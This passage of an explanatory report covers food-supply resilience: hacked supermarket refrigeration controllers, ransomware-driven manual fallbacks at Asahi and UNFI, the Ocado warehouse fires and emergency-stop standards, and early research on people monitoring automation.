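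New software is the cheapest remedy, but many of the controllers can no longer receive it. Danfoss, the Danish company that made most of the equipment in the early reports, told Everitt that it phased out the AK-SC355 in 2016 and that the AK-SM800 reached end of life in 2021. Neither gets security updates. The AK-SM800A is a current model, but the affected units were running outdated software. CERT-FR's advisory also named equipment from Dixell and Copeland. Danfoss said it had long advised customers to update or replace their controllers. That is a fair point, but a fridge easily outlasts the support for its controller. Preminger cautioned that even an up-to-date controller is not safe on the public internet.

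Disconnection works on both old and new models. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told stores to take the controllers off the internet or filter their connections very strictly. The agency's 2014 guide had already told operators never to expose industrial controllers directly to the internet. A report linked in Coker's article said the number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France had dropped by 71% by 15 October. There is some evidence that stricter connections help, as ICA told a Swedish newspaper that the small number of affected stores had connections outside its central network.

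But a store that unplugs the cable may also lose its alarm. In the illustrative calculation, this raises the rate of losses from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000 for a store with a separate cut-out, and from one in 100 years to one in 10 for a store that relied on the alarm alone. Ordinary faults could then cost the second store more than the attack it feared. It would do better to keep an alarm with its own temperature probe and phone connection, and to let engineers in only through a private network, as Preminger recommends.

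Someone on duty all night could notice the warm cabinets and shut off the heaters. At an assumed €20 an hour, staffing a store for eight hours a night costs about €58,000 a year, more than many stores would lose in an attack. Relying on night staff makes sense where people are already restocking shelves, if they know which switch to use. Having staff at a central desk monitor hundreds of stores is cheaper per store but has the same problem as the contractor with forty alarms.

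Hard-wired limits protect against both attacks and ordinary faults, and the main objection to them is their price. A disc costs little, but a technician has to visit every cabinet. Suppose a store has 40 cabinets, and each modification costs €150 and lasts 15 years. The total is €6,000, or €400 a year, excluding testing. If an attack would cost the store €200,000, as at the worse-hit Haguenau store, the modifications pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 500. For a loss of €50,000, the chance must be above 1 in 125.

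In November, the attackers reached about 1 in 47 of Carrefour's Belgian stores. If attacks on that scale happened every year, the cut-outs would be well worth their price. If they happened once in ten years, a store's yearly chance of being attacked would be about 1 in 470. The store would then roughly break even if an attack caused the larger loss, and lose money if it caused the smaller one. The cost objection is therefore fairly strong for a single retailer concerned only with attacks on its stock.

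The case against fitting the cut-out is weaker once its other benefits are counted. It also stops a defrost that sticks through an ordinary fault, and it reduces the risk of a fatal fire. An attack could also cause hundreds of losses on the same night, which a chain or an insurer would find harder to absorb than the same losses spread over decades. The cheapest course is probably to require the limits in new cabinets, where they add little to the cost, and to start modifying old freezers with those that have electric heaters, because the heaters can start fires.

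Supermarkets currently decide how to connect their refrigeration. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that Strubel told the French Senate on 21 October that ANSSI can warn and advise them but cannot impose rules on these connections.

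## Food distributors forced back to pen and paper

The refrigeration attacks ruined food by warming it. Food kept at the right temperature can also go to waste if the computers that record what it is and where it should go stop working and nobody in the warehouse knows what to load onto which lorry.

Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argued in 2026 that food distribution depends dangerously on such records. His reasoning has four steps:

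1. Food now moves because databases and automated approval systems recognise it. If they cannot confirm a shipment, nobody can release, insure, sell or legally distribute it.
2. Software makes more and more of the decisions about where food goes, and people cannot easily question or override them.
3. Companies see manual procedures as a cost and gradually drop them. They also stop training staff for overrides that they never expect to need.
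4. When the system fails, its records stop matching the stock within days. After about 72 hours people have to step in, but by then they may have neither the forms nor the skills.

Alzuhair recommends trained staff and regular drills. His historical example is the 2021 attack on the meat company JBS with *ransomware*, malicious software that encrypts files so attackers can demand payment to unlock them. JBS's plants stopped although the animals, workers and machinery were all there. He writes that some Australian farmers overrode the systems, but doesn't explain how.

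A missing confirmation may mean that the computer is down, but it may also mean that the computer is working properly and has the batch on hold because of a failed test. A canner must hold an underheated batch until an expert clears it, and a warehouse should not release those cans just because its computers are down. Whoever overrides the system needs a way to tell these situations apart.

Alzuhair gives no source for the 72-hour figure, but it and much of the rest of his argument can be checked against two attacks in 2025.

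### Asahi's orders by phone and fax

Asahi has about 40% of Japan's beer market. Its Japanese computer systems began to fail at about 7 a.m. on Monday 29 September 2025. According to Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026), an intruder had entered the network about ten days earlier, gained administrator rights and released ransomware that encrypted several servers and some staff computers.

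At 11 a.m. Asahi disconnected its network, including the links between about 300 sites, and isolated its data centre. This kept the ransomware from spreading, but it also shut down every business system in the data centre. Although disconnecting a server keeps its data safe, here it also caused deliveries to fail.

Asahi Group Holdings (2025) announced the same day that its Japanese companies had suspended orders, shipments and call centres. Most of its 30 factories in Japan also stopped, according to the BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper*. Bridge (2025) reported for Reuters that six factories restarted within the following week. Orders and shipments took much longer to recover than production.

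Asahi staff took orders in person, by telephone and by fax, according to The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025). The company could not at first receive email from outside, The Star's *Asahi ships orders manually after cyberattack* (2025) reports. One wholesaler told the BBC that he now faxed handwritten orders, and that Asahi faxed him back when a lorry was ready to leave the factory.

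AP reported that some emergency shipments left on the Wednesday, with employees entering the information by hand. That was between 41 and 65 hours after the failure, so manual work had begun within Alzuhair's 72 hours. Asahi had needed manual work since Monday morning, when it received the first order that no system could process.

The process safety time varies with the food and how much of it the customer has in stock. One Tokyo bar that relied on an Asahi beer for 80% of its sales ran out of it within a week, according to The Star. A sandwich shop might run out of stock by the next morning.

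### How much Asahi shipped by hand

Reports of how much beer Asahi was shipping seem to contradict each other. In October, the wholesaler in the BBC's report was getting 10–20% of his normal amount. On 12 November, The Star carried a Bloomberg story in which an Asahi spokesperson said shipments were at 10% of normal levels. A day later, *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (Best, 2025) reported that the beer business was shipping about 10% of its former product lines, but that its October revenue was over 90% of the previous year's. The spokesperson's figure therefore probably referred to the range of products rather than the volume of beer.

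Asahi could sell so much with so few products because paperwork limits the number of orders staff can process more than the size of each order. An order for a lorry-load of Super Dry takes no longer to write out than an order for two cases of ginger beer. The company concentrated on core products such as Super Dry. Its soft-drinks business did worse, and Asahi gave that unit's large range as one reason, according to E-malt's *Japan* (2025).

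The October figures below come from Asahi Group Holdings' *Business Progress Update in View of Delayed FY2025 Q3 Results Announcement* (2025), and the others from its 2026 account of the attack.

| Business | October revenue, compared with 2024 | October–December revenue, compared with 2024 | Products handled in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and other alcohol | Over 90% | Low 80s% | 107 |
| Soft drinks | About 60% | About 70% | 350 |
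| Food | Over 70% | About 90% | 944 |

The number of products cannot fully explain the difference, since the food business handled the most products and still did better than soft drinks. October's figures also made the beer business look stronger than it was, because customers rushed to restock when shipments resumed. Just Food reported that beer revenue in November fell to somewhere in the upper 70s as a percentage of the previous year's.

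Electronic ordering returned on 2 and 3 December, after about nine weeks, and delivery times were back to normal by February 2026. Asahi Breweries planned to resume shipping its full range on 7 April, more than six months after the attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Asahi Breweries to Fully Resume Shipments in April* (2026).

Asahi may not regain all of its lost trade when its software is restored. The Star reports that while Asahi was short of beer, its rivals Kirin, Suntory and Sapporo replaced its dispensers and branded glasses in bars, which makes it harder for those bars to switch back.

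### United Natural Foods shuts down its network

United Natural Foods (UNFI) is an American grocery wholesaler whose best-known customer is Whole Foods. It has 52 distribution centres and supplies 30,000 locations, according to CyberScoop. Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025) reports that the company detected an intrusion on 5 June 2025 and shut down its entire network the next day.

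As at Asahi, the company itself stopped deliveries to contain the attack. The head of the grocery chain Market of Choice told Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025) that the shutdown included email and employees' mobile phones. Staff therefore also lost the obvious means of arranging a workaround.

UNFI filled some orders, depending on the technology involved, while some grocers turned to other wholesalers. In its public updates, UNFI (2025) mentioned "manual workarounds" but did not describe them. By 13 June the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving again. Online ordering returned on 16 June, and the company said on 26 June that it had restored its core systems.

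By then many shops had run short. Claims Journal (2025) reported on 11 June that some shelves had no ice cream, bread or other goods. Some pharmacies could not fill prescriptions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network’s vulnerability* (2025). Market of Choice was still getting incomplete deliveries on the weekend of 21 June, five days after online ordering returned.

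UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350–400 million and its total pre-tax costs at $65–75 million, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). The costs included $20 million for extra labour, spoilage and the inefficiency of manual work.

Sandy Douglas, the chief executive, declined to say what percentage of normal operations the company was managing, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. UNFI expected sales of about $31.7 billion for the year, or $87 million a day. If it lost all of the $350–400 million in the 20 days from 6 June, it kept

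$$1 - \frac{350\ \text{to}\ 400}{20 \times 87} \approx 77\text{–}80\%$$

of its normal sales over that time. If it lost all of it in the ten days before online ordering returned, it kept only 54–60% during those days. The first few days were probably worse than either average.

The manual work was expensive for a business with such thin margins. UNFI would have sold about $1.4 billion of goods in those 20 days, so the $20 million comes to nearly 1.5% of sales. The company expected its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation to be only about 1.7% of sales that year. The workarounds therefore kept many shops supplied at little or no profit.

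UNFI expected its insurance to be adequate for the incident, according to SecurityWeek. Insurance protects the company's shareholders but does not help a patient who cannot get a prescription filled, so a wholesaler has less reason to pay for a good fallback than the people who depend on it would like.

In both attacks, people switched off the systems for good reasons and then had too little to replace them with. Neither attack supports Alzuhair's point about opaque decisions, because no algorithm blocked the release of the beer or the bread.

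### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday 12 November 2026, causing problems for food companies. Robinson (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage hits global food and drink* that there were almost 140,000 complaints about the email program Outlook that evening and that problems continued into Friday.

A senior source at a large British fresh-food supplier thought companies could still fill orders, because many process orders on their own systems, but would have trouble "communicating on anything around them". The source was partly guessing, but Asda's experience fits this account. The supermarket could not register new online customers or reset passwords, but its stores ran normally and had no supply problems.

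The outage might have done more damage where staff use a Microsoft account to log in to the ordering system. In *What the Microsoft outage reveals about digital ID and supply chain risk*, Best (2026) warns that the failure of one central log-in platform can halt operations as well as communication. Such a failure could also lock staff out of the emergency plan if the only copy is in an online folder.

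### What a manual fallback consists of

To ship food without its main system, a distributor needs:

- **Recent copies of the orders and the stock list**, on paper or on a computer with no network connection. In many large warehouses, software puts each pallet wherever there is room, so nobody can find much without the list. If someone prints it every night, it is at most a day old when the system fails.
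- **A person on each shift with authority to release goods**, and a separate list of batches on hold. This person can release food that is in date, has stayed at the right temperature and is not on the list. If the list is missing, any food that might be on it should wait.
- **Paper forms** for orders, picking and deliveries, with a space for the batch number. Without batch numbers, a company that later discovers one bad batch may have to recall everything it shipped by hand.
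- **Trained staff with a printed list of phone numbers.** Asahi's staff had no outside email and UNFI's had no work phones, so a plan that begins with a group message would have failed at both companies.
- **Reconciliation afterwards.** Someone must enter every paper order and delivery into the restored system and count the stock. Otherwise the system may offer customers goods that have already gone, or send the same order twice.

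Records and stock soon stop matching, as Alzuhair says, but careful paperwork lets staff correct the records later. Producing accurate accounts can also take months. On 27 November 2025, two months after the attack, Asahi Group Holdings still could not give accurate revenue figures for its Japanese and East Asian business for January to September.

### Ten days at a fifth of normal volume

Suppose a distributor normally receives and ships 1,000 pallets a day. Of these, 200 hold fresh food that must leave within three days, counting the day it arrives. The other 800 hold tins, frozen food and other goods that keep for months. Then the computers fail. Suppliers keep delivering, but staff can ship only 200 pallets a day by hand, which is 20% of normal and the upper end of what the Japanese wholesaler managed.

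The backlog grows by 800 pallets a day whichever pallets the staff ship, but the amount that spoils depends on what they ship first. If they fill orders as they come in, only a fifth of what they ship is fresh food, or 40 pallets a day. Of the 200 fresh pallets that arrive on the first day, 120 leave in time and 80 spoil. The staff then have only one day left to ship the second day's fresh pallets, so 160 of those spoil, and the same happens with every later delivery. If the staff ship the fresh food first, none of it spoils.

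| End of day | Unshipped pallets | Spoiled, if staff fill orders as they come | Spoiled, if staff ship fresh food first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 400 | 0 |
| 7 | 5,600 | 720 | 0 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 0 |

The backlog lasts longer than the failure. If the computers return after ten days and the warehouse can then ship 1,200 pallets a day, only 200 of those can come from the backlog, so clearing all 8,000 backlogged pallets takes 40 days. In practice, many customers would cancel their backlogged orders and buy elsewhere. The warehouse might also run out of space and have to turn suppliers away.

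Staff can ship more than 20% of the normal volume if they choose the orders well, as Asahi did. Suppose the 1,000 pallets normally come from 5,000 order lines, each for one product and one customer, and staff can process 1,000 lines a day by hand. An average line is a fifth of a pallet, so 1,000 average lines fill 200 pallets. But if the 1,000 largest lines average 0.6 of a pallet, staff can ship 600 pallets a day with the same paperwork by processing only those.

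However, the largest orders may not be for fresh food, and neither rule necessarily puts the most needed food first. Infant formula keeps for months, so a rule based on freshness would delay it, even though babies who depend on it can't easily switch to another food. Asahi gave priority to formula and baby food because of their "high social demand", Best reports. Favouring large orders also hurts small customers. The owner of a small Tokyo restaurant told the BBC that her supplier was keeping most of its beer for bigger restaurants. Managers should settle these priorities in advance, since a busy clerk will probably serve whoever called first.

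### Whether to buy a second system instead

A modern distributor cannot handle its full volume on paper. If it takes six minutes to write down an order line and copy it onto a picking list, 5,000 lines a day take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If these workers get 1 line in 100 wrong, they make 50 mistakes a day. The training and printed lists also cost money every year, even if the system never fails. A company might do better to buy a second computer system that could handle all 1,000 pallets.

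This is a good argument against doing everything by hand, but a weaker one against a plan to process 1,000 lines that way, which would take about 13 people. A second system also works well when a server burns out, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to reach both. The company can protect the second system by giving it separate log-ins and no permanent connection to the first, but then its records are always somewhat out of date.

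Restoring from backups can be slow too. Asahi confirmed that its backups were safe, but it restored its systems in phases as it checked them, and electronic ordering took nine weeks to return.

Companies that buy their software as a service are still at risk. According to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*, an attack on the software supplier Blue Yonder disrupted fresh-food warehouse systems at Morrisons and Sainsbury's, and some Starbucks stores had to schedule employees with pen and paper.

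A shop can also protect itself by having a second wholesaler. LaBonne's, a grocer that gets much of its stock from the distributor Bozzuto's, ran out of some UNFI items in June 2025 but told Grocery Dive that the disruption was not a significant problem. A second supplier works best as a backup when few other customers turn to it at the same time. When Asahi's customers turned to Kirin and Suntory, both companies had to adjust their shipments to cope with the demand.

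The best arrangement for a large distributor is probably an isolated backup system for its most important orders, with enough paper and trained staff to keep fresh food and essentials moving until that system is running. IO+'s *Cyberattacks on food logistics* (2026), written after an incident disrupted logistics at the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, also recommends being able to switch quickly to a simpler, more analogue way of working.

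It is hard to tell how many companies could do so. Alzuhair says they are abandoning manual procedures, and people lose skills they never use. But Ben Fletcher, head of the trade body Logistics UK, told Robinson during the Microsoft outage that many food businesses train regularly for such events and keep manual processes ready. Neither gives figures, and Fletcher, as head of a trade body, has a reason to sound reassuring.

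There is also little evidence on how much drills help. Asahi's published list of improvements includes drills for recovering its computer systems, but not for taking orders or shipping by hand.

Suppose the distributor in the example drills 13 clerks and 40 warehouse workers for one eight-hour day a year, at €30 an hour each. That costs 53 × 8 × 30 = €12,720. Without practice, the staff might take five days to start shipping 200 pallets a day, and the first three days' deliveries of fresh food would spoil. With practice, they would start at once and save those 600 pallets. If each pallet is worth €1,000, the drills would save €600,000 per failure and pay for themselves if such a failure happens more than once in about 47 years.

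The result depends heavily on the five-day assumption. If untrained staff could reach 200 pallets a day by the third day, they would save all the fresh food and the drill would save no extra food. Asahi shipped only some emergency orders on the third day. UNFI needed about a week to get the vast majority of its centres shipping and receiving again, so five days is not an especially pessimistic assumption for a large distributor.

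## Robot grocery warehouses and the emergency stop

Asahi's staff could fill handwritten orders because they could reach the pallets of beer on foot. The British online grocer Ocado stores groceries in solid blocks of crates that only robots can reach. If the robots stop, paper forms and trained clerks are of little use, and Ocado has to supply customers from another site.

### How a grid warehouse works

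When Ocado commissioned its warehouse at Andover, in southern England, in 2015, no other building in the UK used the same technology. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the warehouse had two storage blocks, or *grids*, one chilled and one at room temperature. Each was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high.

The crates in a grid are stacked in columns with no aisles between them, and rails run across the top in both directions. A robot drives along the rails, stops above a column, lifts out the top crate and takes it to a station at the edge, where someone picks out the groceries. If the crate it needs is lower down, robots must first move the ones above. A central computer sends each robot its jobs and route over a private mobile network and keeps the robots out of each other's way.

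Leaving out the aisles saves a lot of floor space, but it also leaves pickers nowhere to walk. Suppose the crates are 30 cm high, so a column holds 20. A crate chosen at random then has 9.5 others on top of it. If a person standing on the rails needs three minutes to dig out one product and put the other crates back, an order of 40 products takes two hours. The Andover site processed 30,000 orders a week, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire*, which comes to

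$$30{,}000 \times 2 = 60{,}000 \text{ hours a week},$$

or 1,500 people working 40 hours each, on a surface with no floor. Popular products probably sit near the top, which would help, but not by enough. The pickers also could not safely share the rails with moving robots.

### The Andover fire

The fire began in the early hours of 5 February 2019. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority reconstructed the first hour, partly from Ocado's own cameras:

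| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.41 a.m. | Electricity arcs while a robot is charging and starts a fire |
| 2.15 | An engineer sees the fire, and staff try to put it out themselves |
| 2.26 | The sprinklers come on |
| Soon after | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| About 2.45 | Staff call the fire service |

The charger had set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The building's detection system, which samples the air for early signs of fire, failed to work as designed, so detection took 34 minutes, more than half of the hour before the call.

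The rest of the delay came from the engineers' attempt to fight the fire. The attempt was understandable, because a burning lid looks like something an extinguisher can put out, but one of them could have phoned the fire service at 2.15 while the others fought the fire. An unnecessary trip by a fire engine would have done very little harm.

Turning off the sprinklers is harder to defend. BAFSA, a British trade body for sprinkler companies, writes that staff hoped to finish putting out the fire themselves. Unlike the one-directional override on a pasteuriser, the sprinkler valve at Andover let staff remove a protection during the emergency it was meant for. A building needs such a valve for repairs and to limit water damage once a fire is out. A sensible rule would let only the fire service order the valve closed during a fire, which at worst would mean more water damage to the groceries.

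Accounts differ on how much those five minutes mattered. BAFSA argues that the sprinklers could have kept the fire small for hours if staff had left them on. In July 2019, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority called the shut-off a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure. Two months later, in *Ocado Fire February 2019* (2019), the authority found it "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented".

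Both organisations have an interest in the answer. BAFSA promotes sprinklers, and the authority's second report partly defended its own firefighters, who arrived an hour after the fire started. The fire had burned for 45 minutes before the first sprinkler opened. The shut-off clearly made things worse, but the building might have burned down anyway.

Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked on the fire for four days. They tried foam, hoses and ultra-high-pressure lances, but couldn't reach the burning crates deep in the grid. The fire destroyed the building and forced some residents to leave their homes. Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

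An emergency stop for the robots would not have put the fire out, because a stationary robot burns as well as a moving one.

### The Erith fire

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's much larger warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started another fire. This time the building survived, and Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid.

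| | Andover, 2019 | Erith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Electrical fault in a charger | Collision of three robots |
| Normal volume | 30,000 orders a week | Up to 150,000 orders a week |
| Damage | The whole building | Less than 1% of the grid |
| First orders from the site afterwards | About two and a half years later, from a new building | Within a week |

Ocado credited its fire protection, much of which it had added after a 2019 safety review. Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault* reports that one such change was a plan to put heat sensors in the room-temperature grids, since only the chilled grids had them. The charger that failed was an early model that Ocado used only at Andover.

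The improvements probably helped, but the two fires also differed in other ways. The Erith fire started around midday, when about 800 people were in the building to notice it, and nobody reported that the sprinklers had been turned off. Even so, about 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring it under control, from a call at 12.42 p.m. to 2.17 the next morning (London Fire Brigade, *Warehouse fire*, 2021).

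The part of Erith that people could run recovered first. Within three days of the fire, staff were using the site as a "spoke", a depot from which vans deliver orders. The robots fulfilled their first orders within a week, but Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) forecast that the site would not reach full capacity until the end of November, more than four months after the fire.

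Ocado's retail business estimated that it lost 300,000 orders, worth £35 million, in the seven weeks to 29 August. That is about 43,000 orders a week, less than a third of what Erith could handle. Other warehouses made up some of the difference. The estimate excludes Morrisons, a supermarket chain that also used Erith for online orders. After insurance, Ocado expected the fire to cost it about £10 million.

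### Three ways to stop a machine

People still work near these robots. Packers stand at the edge of the grid, technicians fetch broken robots, and staff in other warehouses work alongside driverless trucks. All of them need a way to stop a machine quickly.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives short definitions, to which the table adds the main weakness of each:

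| Category | How the machine stops | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The machine may coast, or brake so hard that it throws its load |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then the power goes off | The controls must keep working until the machine has stopped |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and the power stays on | A fault in the controls could set the machine moving again |

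Category 2 suits a robot that is waiting for another to pass. *Safety of machinery* (2006), an earlier edition of the International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, requires category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop. The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 after assessing the machine's risks.

The current edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires that one human action, such as pressing a red button, be enough to trigger the emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function of the machine. It must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people, so the robots' emergency stop must not also shut off the sprinkler pumps.

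ISO also requires designers to consider the consequences of an emergency stop in advance, so that the person at the button does not have to think about them before pressing it. This works for a warehouse robot, since stopping one by mistake only causes a delay. The standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Why restarting takes a separate act

Suppose a technician is kneeling on the grid beside a broken robot when another robot starts towards her. A colleague at the edge presses the button. The sequence should then be:

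1. The button locks in the pressed position, and the robots stop.
2. Any start command, whether from a person or the central computer, has no effect.
3. Someone finds out why the button was pressed and checks that the technician is off the grid.
4. A person releases the button by hand. This permits a restart but does not cause one.
5. Someone gives a separate command to start.

If releasing the button restarted the robots, a passer-by who thought it was stuck could kill the technician. The central computer is also a danger because it still has orders queued and would restart the robots as soon as it could. Requiring two separate acts to restart them prevents a single mistake from setting them moving. The 2006 edition also requires that, when two people press different buttons, each button be reset where it was pressed, so that one person cannot cancel another's emergency stop.

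### Stopping a robot that carries a load

A driverless truck is moving at 2 metres per second with a stack of crates 1.8 metres high and 0.6 metres deep. If the weight is even, the centre of gravity is 0.9 metres up and 0.3 metres behind the front edge. The stack starts to tip forwards when the truck slows at more than about

$$9.8 \times \frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 3.3\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

In a category 0 stop, the power goes off and spring-loaded brakes clamp on. Say they slow the truck at 4 m/s². It stops within half a metre, but the crates may land on the person it was trying to avoid. In a category 1 stop, the motors could slow the truck at a gentler 1.5 m/s². The crates stay up, but the truck needs

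$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 1.5} \approx 1.3\ \text{metres}$$

to stop, plus the distance it covers before it starts to brake. Category 1 is the better choice if the truck's sensors can detect a person well beyond that distance.

*ISO 3691-4:2023*, from the US standards body ANSI, explains that driverless trucks need brakes that act when the power supply fails. A flat battery would therefore stop the truck suddenly, whichever stop category the designer had chosen. The load must also stay in place during an emergency stop, so the designer needs either clamps to hold the crates or gentler brakes. Clamps cost more and slow down loading, but they let the truck stop in a shorter distance.

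If an emergency stop cuts all power to a robot arm that holds a crate by suction, the arm drops the crate. ISO notes that some equipment, such as magnetic chucks and brakes, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. For the suction arm, the designer could cut power to the motors but leave the suction pump on.

### Keeping the AI away from the brakes

An AI system may plan the truck's route, but a simple safety layer should decide whether the truck stops for a person. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a small safety controller stops the truck if that distance falls below a fixed limit. The route planner cannot delay or cancel the stop. The separate safety computer in an American dairy works on the same principle.

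Engineers keep the simple layer separate mainly because they can show how reliable it is. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robot arms, uses "performance levels", which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives level d as the default for a protective stop, which is triggered by a sensor. That level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a scanner, a small controller and a brake from data on their parts.

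Nobody can do the same for a neural network, so its operator would have to rely on testing. To show with 95% confidence that the network meets the level d limit, the operator would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 500 trucks running day and night would take 250 days to reach that total. If the developer then updated the network, the count would have to start again.

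The emergency-stop button has a lower default, level c, which allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours. Although the button is the most visible safety device on the machine, its default is lower because it is a backup for the automatic protection. Under ISO 13850, designers may not use it as a substitute for that protection. Someone who is about to be hit may have no time to reach the button.

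The current edition of ISO 10218, from 2025, requires the robot itself to have more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. One addition is a "normal stop" for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift. It must not make the robot drop its load, and it should discourage workers from using the emergency button as an off switch. In September 2026, the EU listed the standard under its Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation is due to replace. Manufacturers who follow the standard can now presume that they meet the directive's requirements in the areas the standard covers.

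These rules do not cover grid robots well. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes mobile platforms from ISO 10218. The standard for driverless trucks, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers autonomous mobile robots but excludes trucks guided only by rails or other mechanical means. It also excludes the additional hazards of working in freezers. A robot that runs on rails above chilled food therefore probably falls outside both standards, so its maker has to rely on general standards such as ISO 13850 and on its own risk assessment.

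One objection to the separation is that the AI may be better at recognising danger. A camera system might predict that a packer is about to step out from behind a stack, while a scanner detects her only once she has done so. The AI can still help if it may slow or stop the truck but never overrule the scanner. This arrangement is compatible with the view in the title of EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026).

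A more serious limitation is that scanning for people would not have prevented the Erith fire, in which robots hit each other. If a collision can start a fire in a building with 800 people inside, keeping the robots apart is also a safety function and should not depend on the central traffic computer alone.

### Limiting what a stop shuts down

At 150,000 orders a week, a warehouse the size of Erith handles about 890 an hour. A 20-minute full stop delays about 300 orders, and the robots can catch up later if they have spare capacity. The groceries are not harmed as long as the button leaves the refrigeration running. An injury is much harder to undo, so a full stop is clearly right when someone may be in danger. But staff who know that the button halts deliveries across a region may hesitate to press it, even though ISO wants them to press it without weighing the effects.

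Designers can divide the grid into zones that stop separately. ISO allows for this through the "span of control", its term for the section of machinery that a particular button stops. The sensor maker Leuze advises that a button should stop the entire machine unless that would create hazards. Lost orders are not a hazard in that sense, so the designer would have to show that robots from the next zone cannot reach the person who needs protection.

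Zones also preserve fewer orders than one might expect. Suppose a grid has four zones, each product is in only one of them, and one zone stops. Three-quarters of the products are still available, but the chance that all 40 products in an order are among them is

$$0.75^{40} \approx 0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000. Nearly every customer would get an incomplete delivery. If the grocer keeps each product in two zones, the robots can still complete every order, though more slowly. The price is more stock, and some of the extra fresh food will go out of date.

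A fire can spread from one zone to the next unless a physical gap separates them. A firebreak 3 metres wide across a grid the size of Andover's would take up 240 of its 9,600 square metres, or 2.5% of the storage space. That seems a small loss compared with a £100 million fire, and the gap would also give firefighters a way in. However, robots would need bridges to cross it, and fire might spread across the bridges.

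Spare capacity at other sites protects against the loss of a whole building. After Andover burned down, Ocado brought forward its plans to expand Erith. When Erith caught fire, the rebuilt Andover warehouse and a new one at Purfleet helped replace its capacity. By September 2021, Ocado's warehouses could handle just over 600,000 orders a week once fully running, while customers had placed an average of 338,000 a week over the summer. Even without Erith, the company would have had enough nominal capacity to meet that demand.

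But Ocado had built that capacity for future growth, and each new customer leaves less of it spare. A grocer with a single robotic warehouse has no such reserve, although if it also has ordinary shops, staff there could pick some online orders from the shelves. Spare sites also give less protection if they all run the same software, because one bad update could stop every grid at once.

The remaining option is to keep the warehouse open but run it more cautiously. Halving the robots' speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but each trip takes about twice as long. Ocado accepted a similar loss of capacity at Erith, where it kept temporary safety measures in place for months after the fire. It planned to return to full capacity in time for Christmas.

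## Experiments on people who monitor automation

A laser scanner stops a warehouse truck whether or not anyone is paying attention. For faults that the designers did not foresee, companies usually rely on a person to watch the machine and step in. Psychologists have studied this job for more than seventy years and found that even well-motivated people do it badly.

### The work that automation leaves over

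In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate, often because they think human operators are unreliable. Operators handle the rest, mostly rare and difficult cases, without the everyday work that used to keep them in practice.

Her examples came from process plants and aircraft. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process no better than a beginner when taking over. Operators usually take over when something is wrong, and controlling the process then takes more skill than normal.

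The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A technician woken by an alarm, or a remote helper who takes over a driverless vehicle, has no such preparation and so needs longer to decide what to do.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, which nobody did at Buncefield.

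Companies also tend to install a computer because it decides better or faster than people. An operator cannot check such decisions as the computer makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and from industrial experience. Later researchers tested parts of her argument in the laboratory.

### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

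*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on how well people supervise a machine that usually works. The 40 volunteers used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first experiment in more detail.

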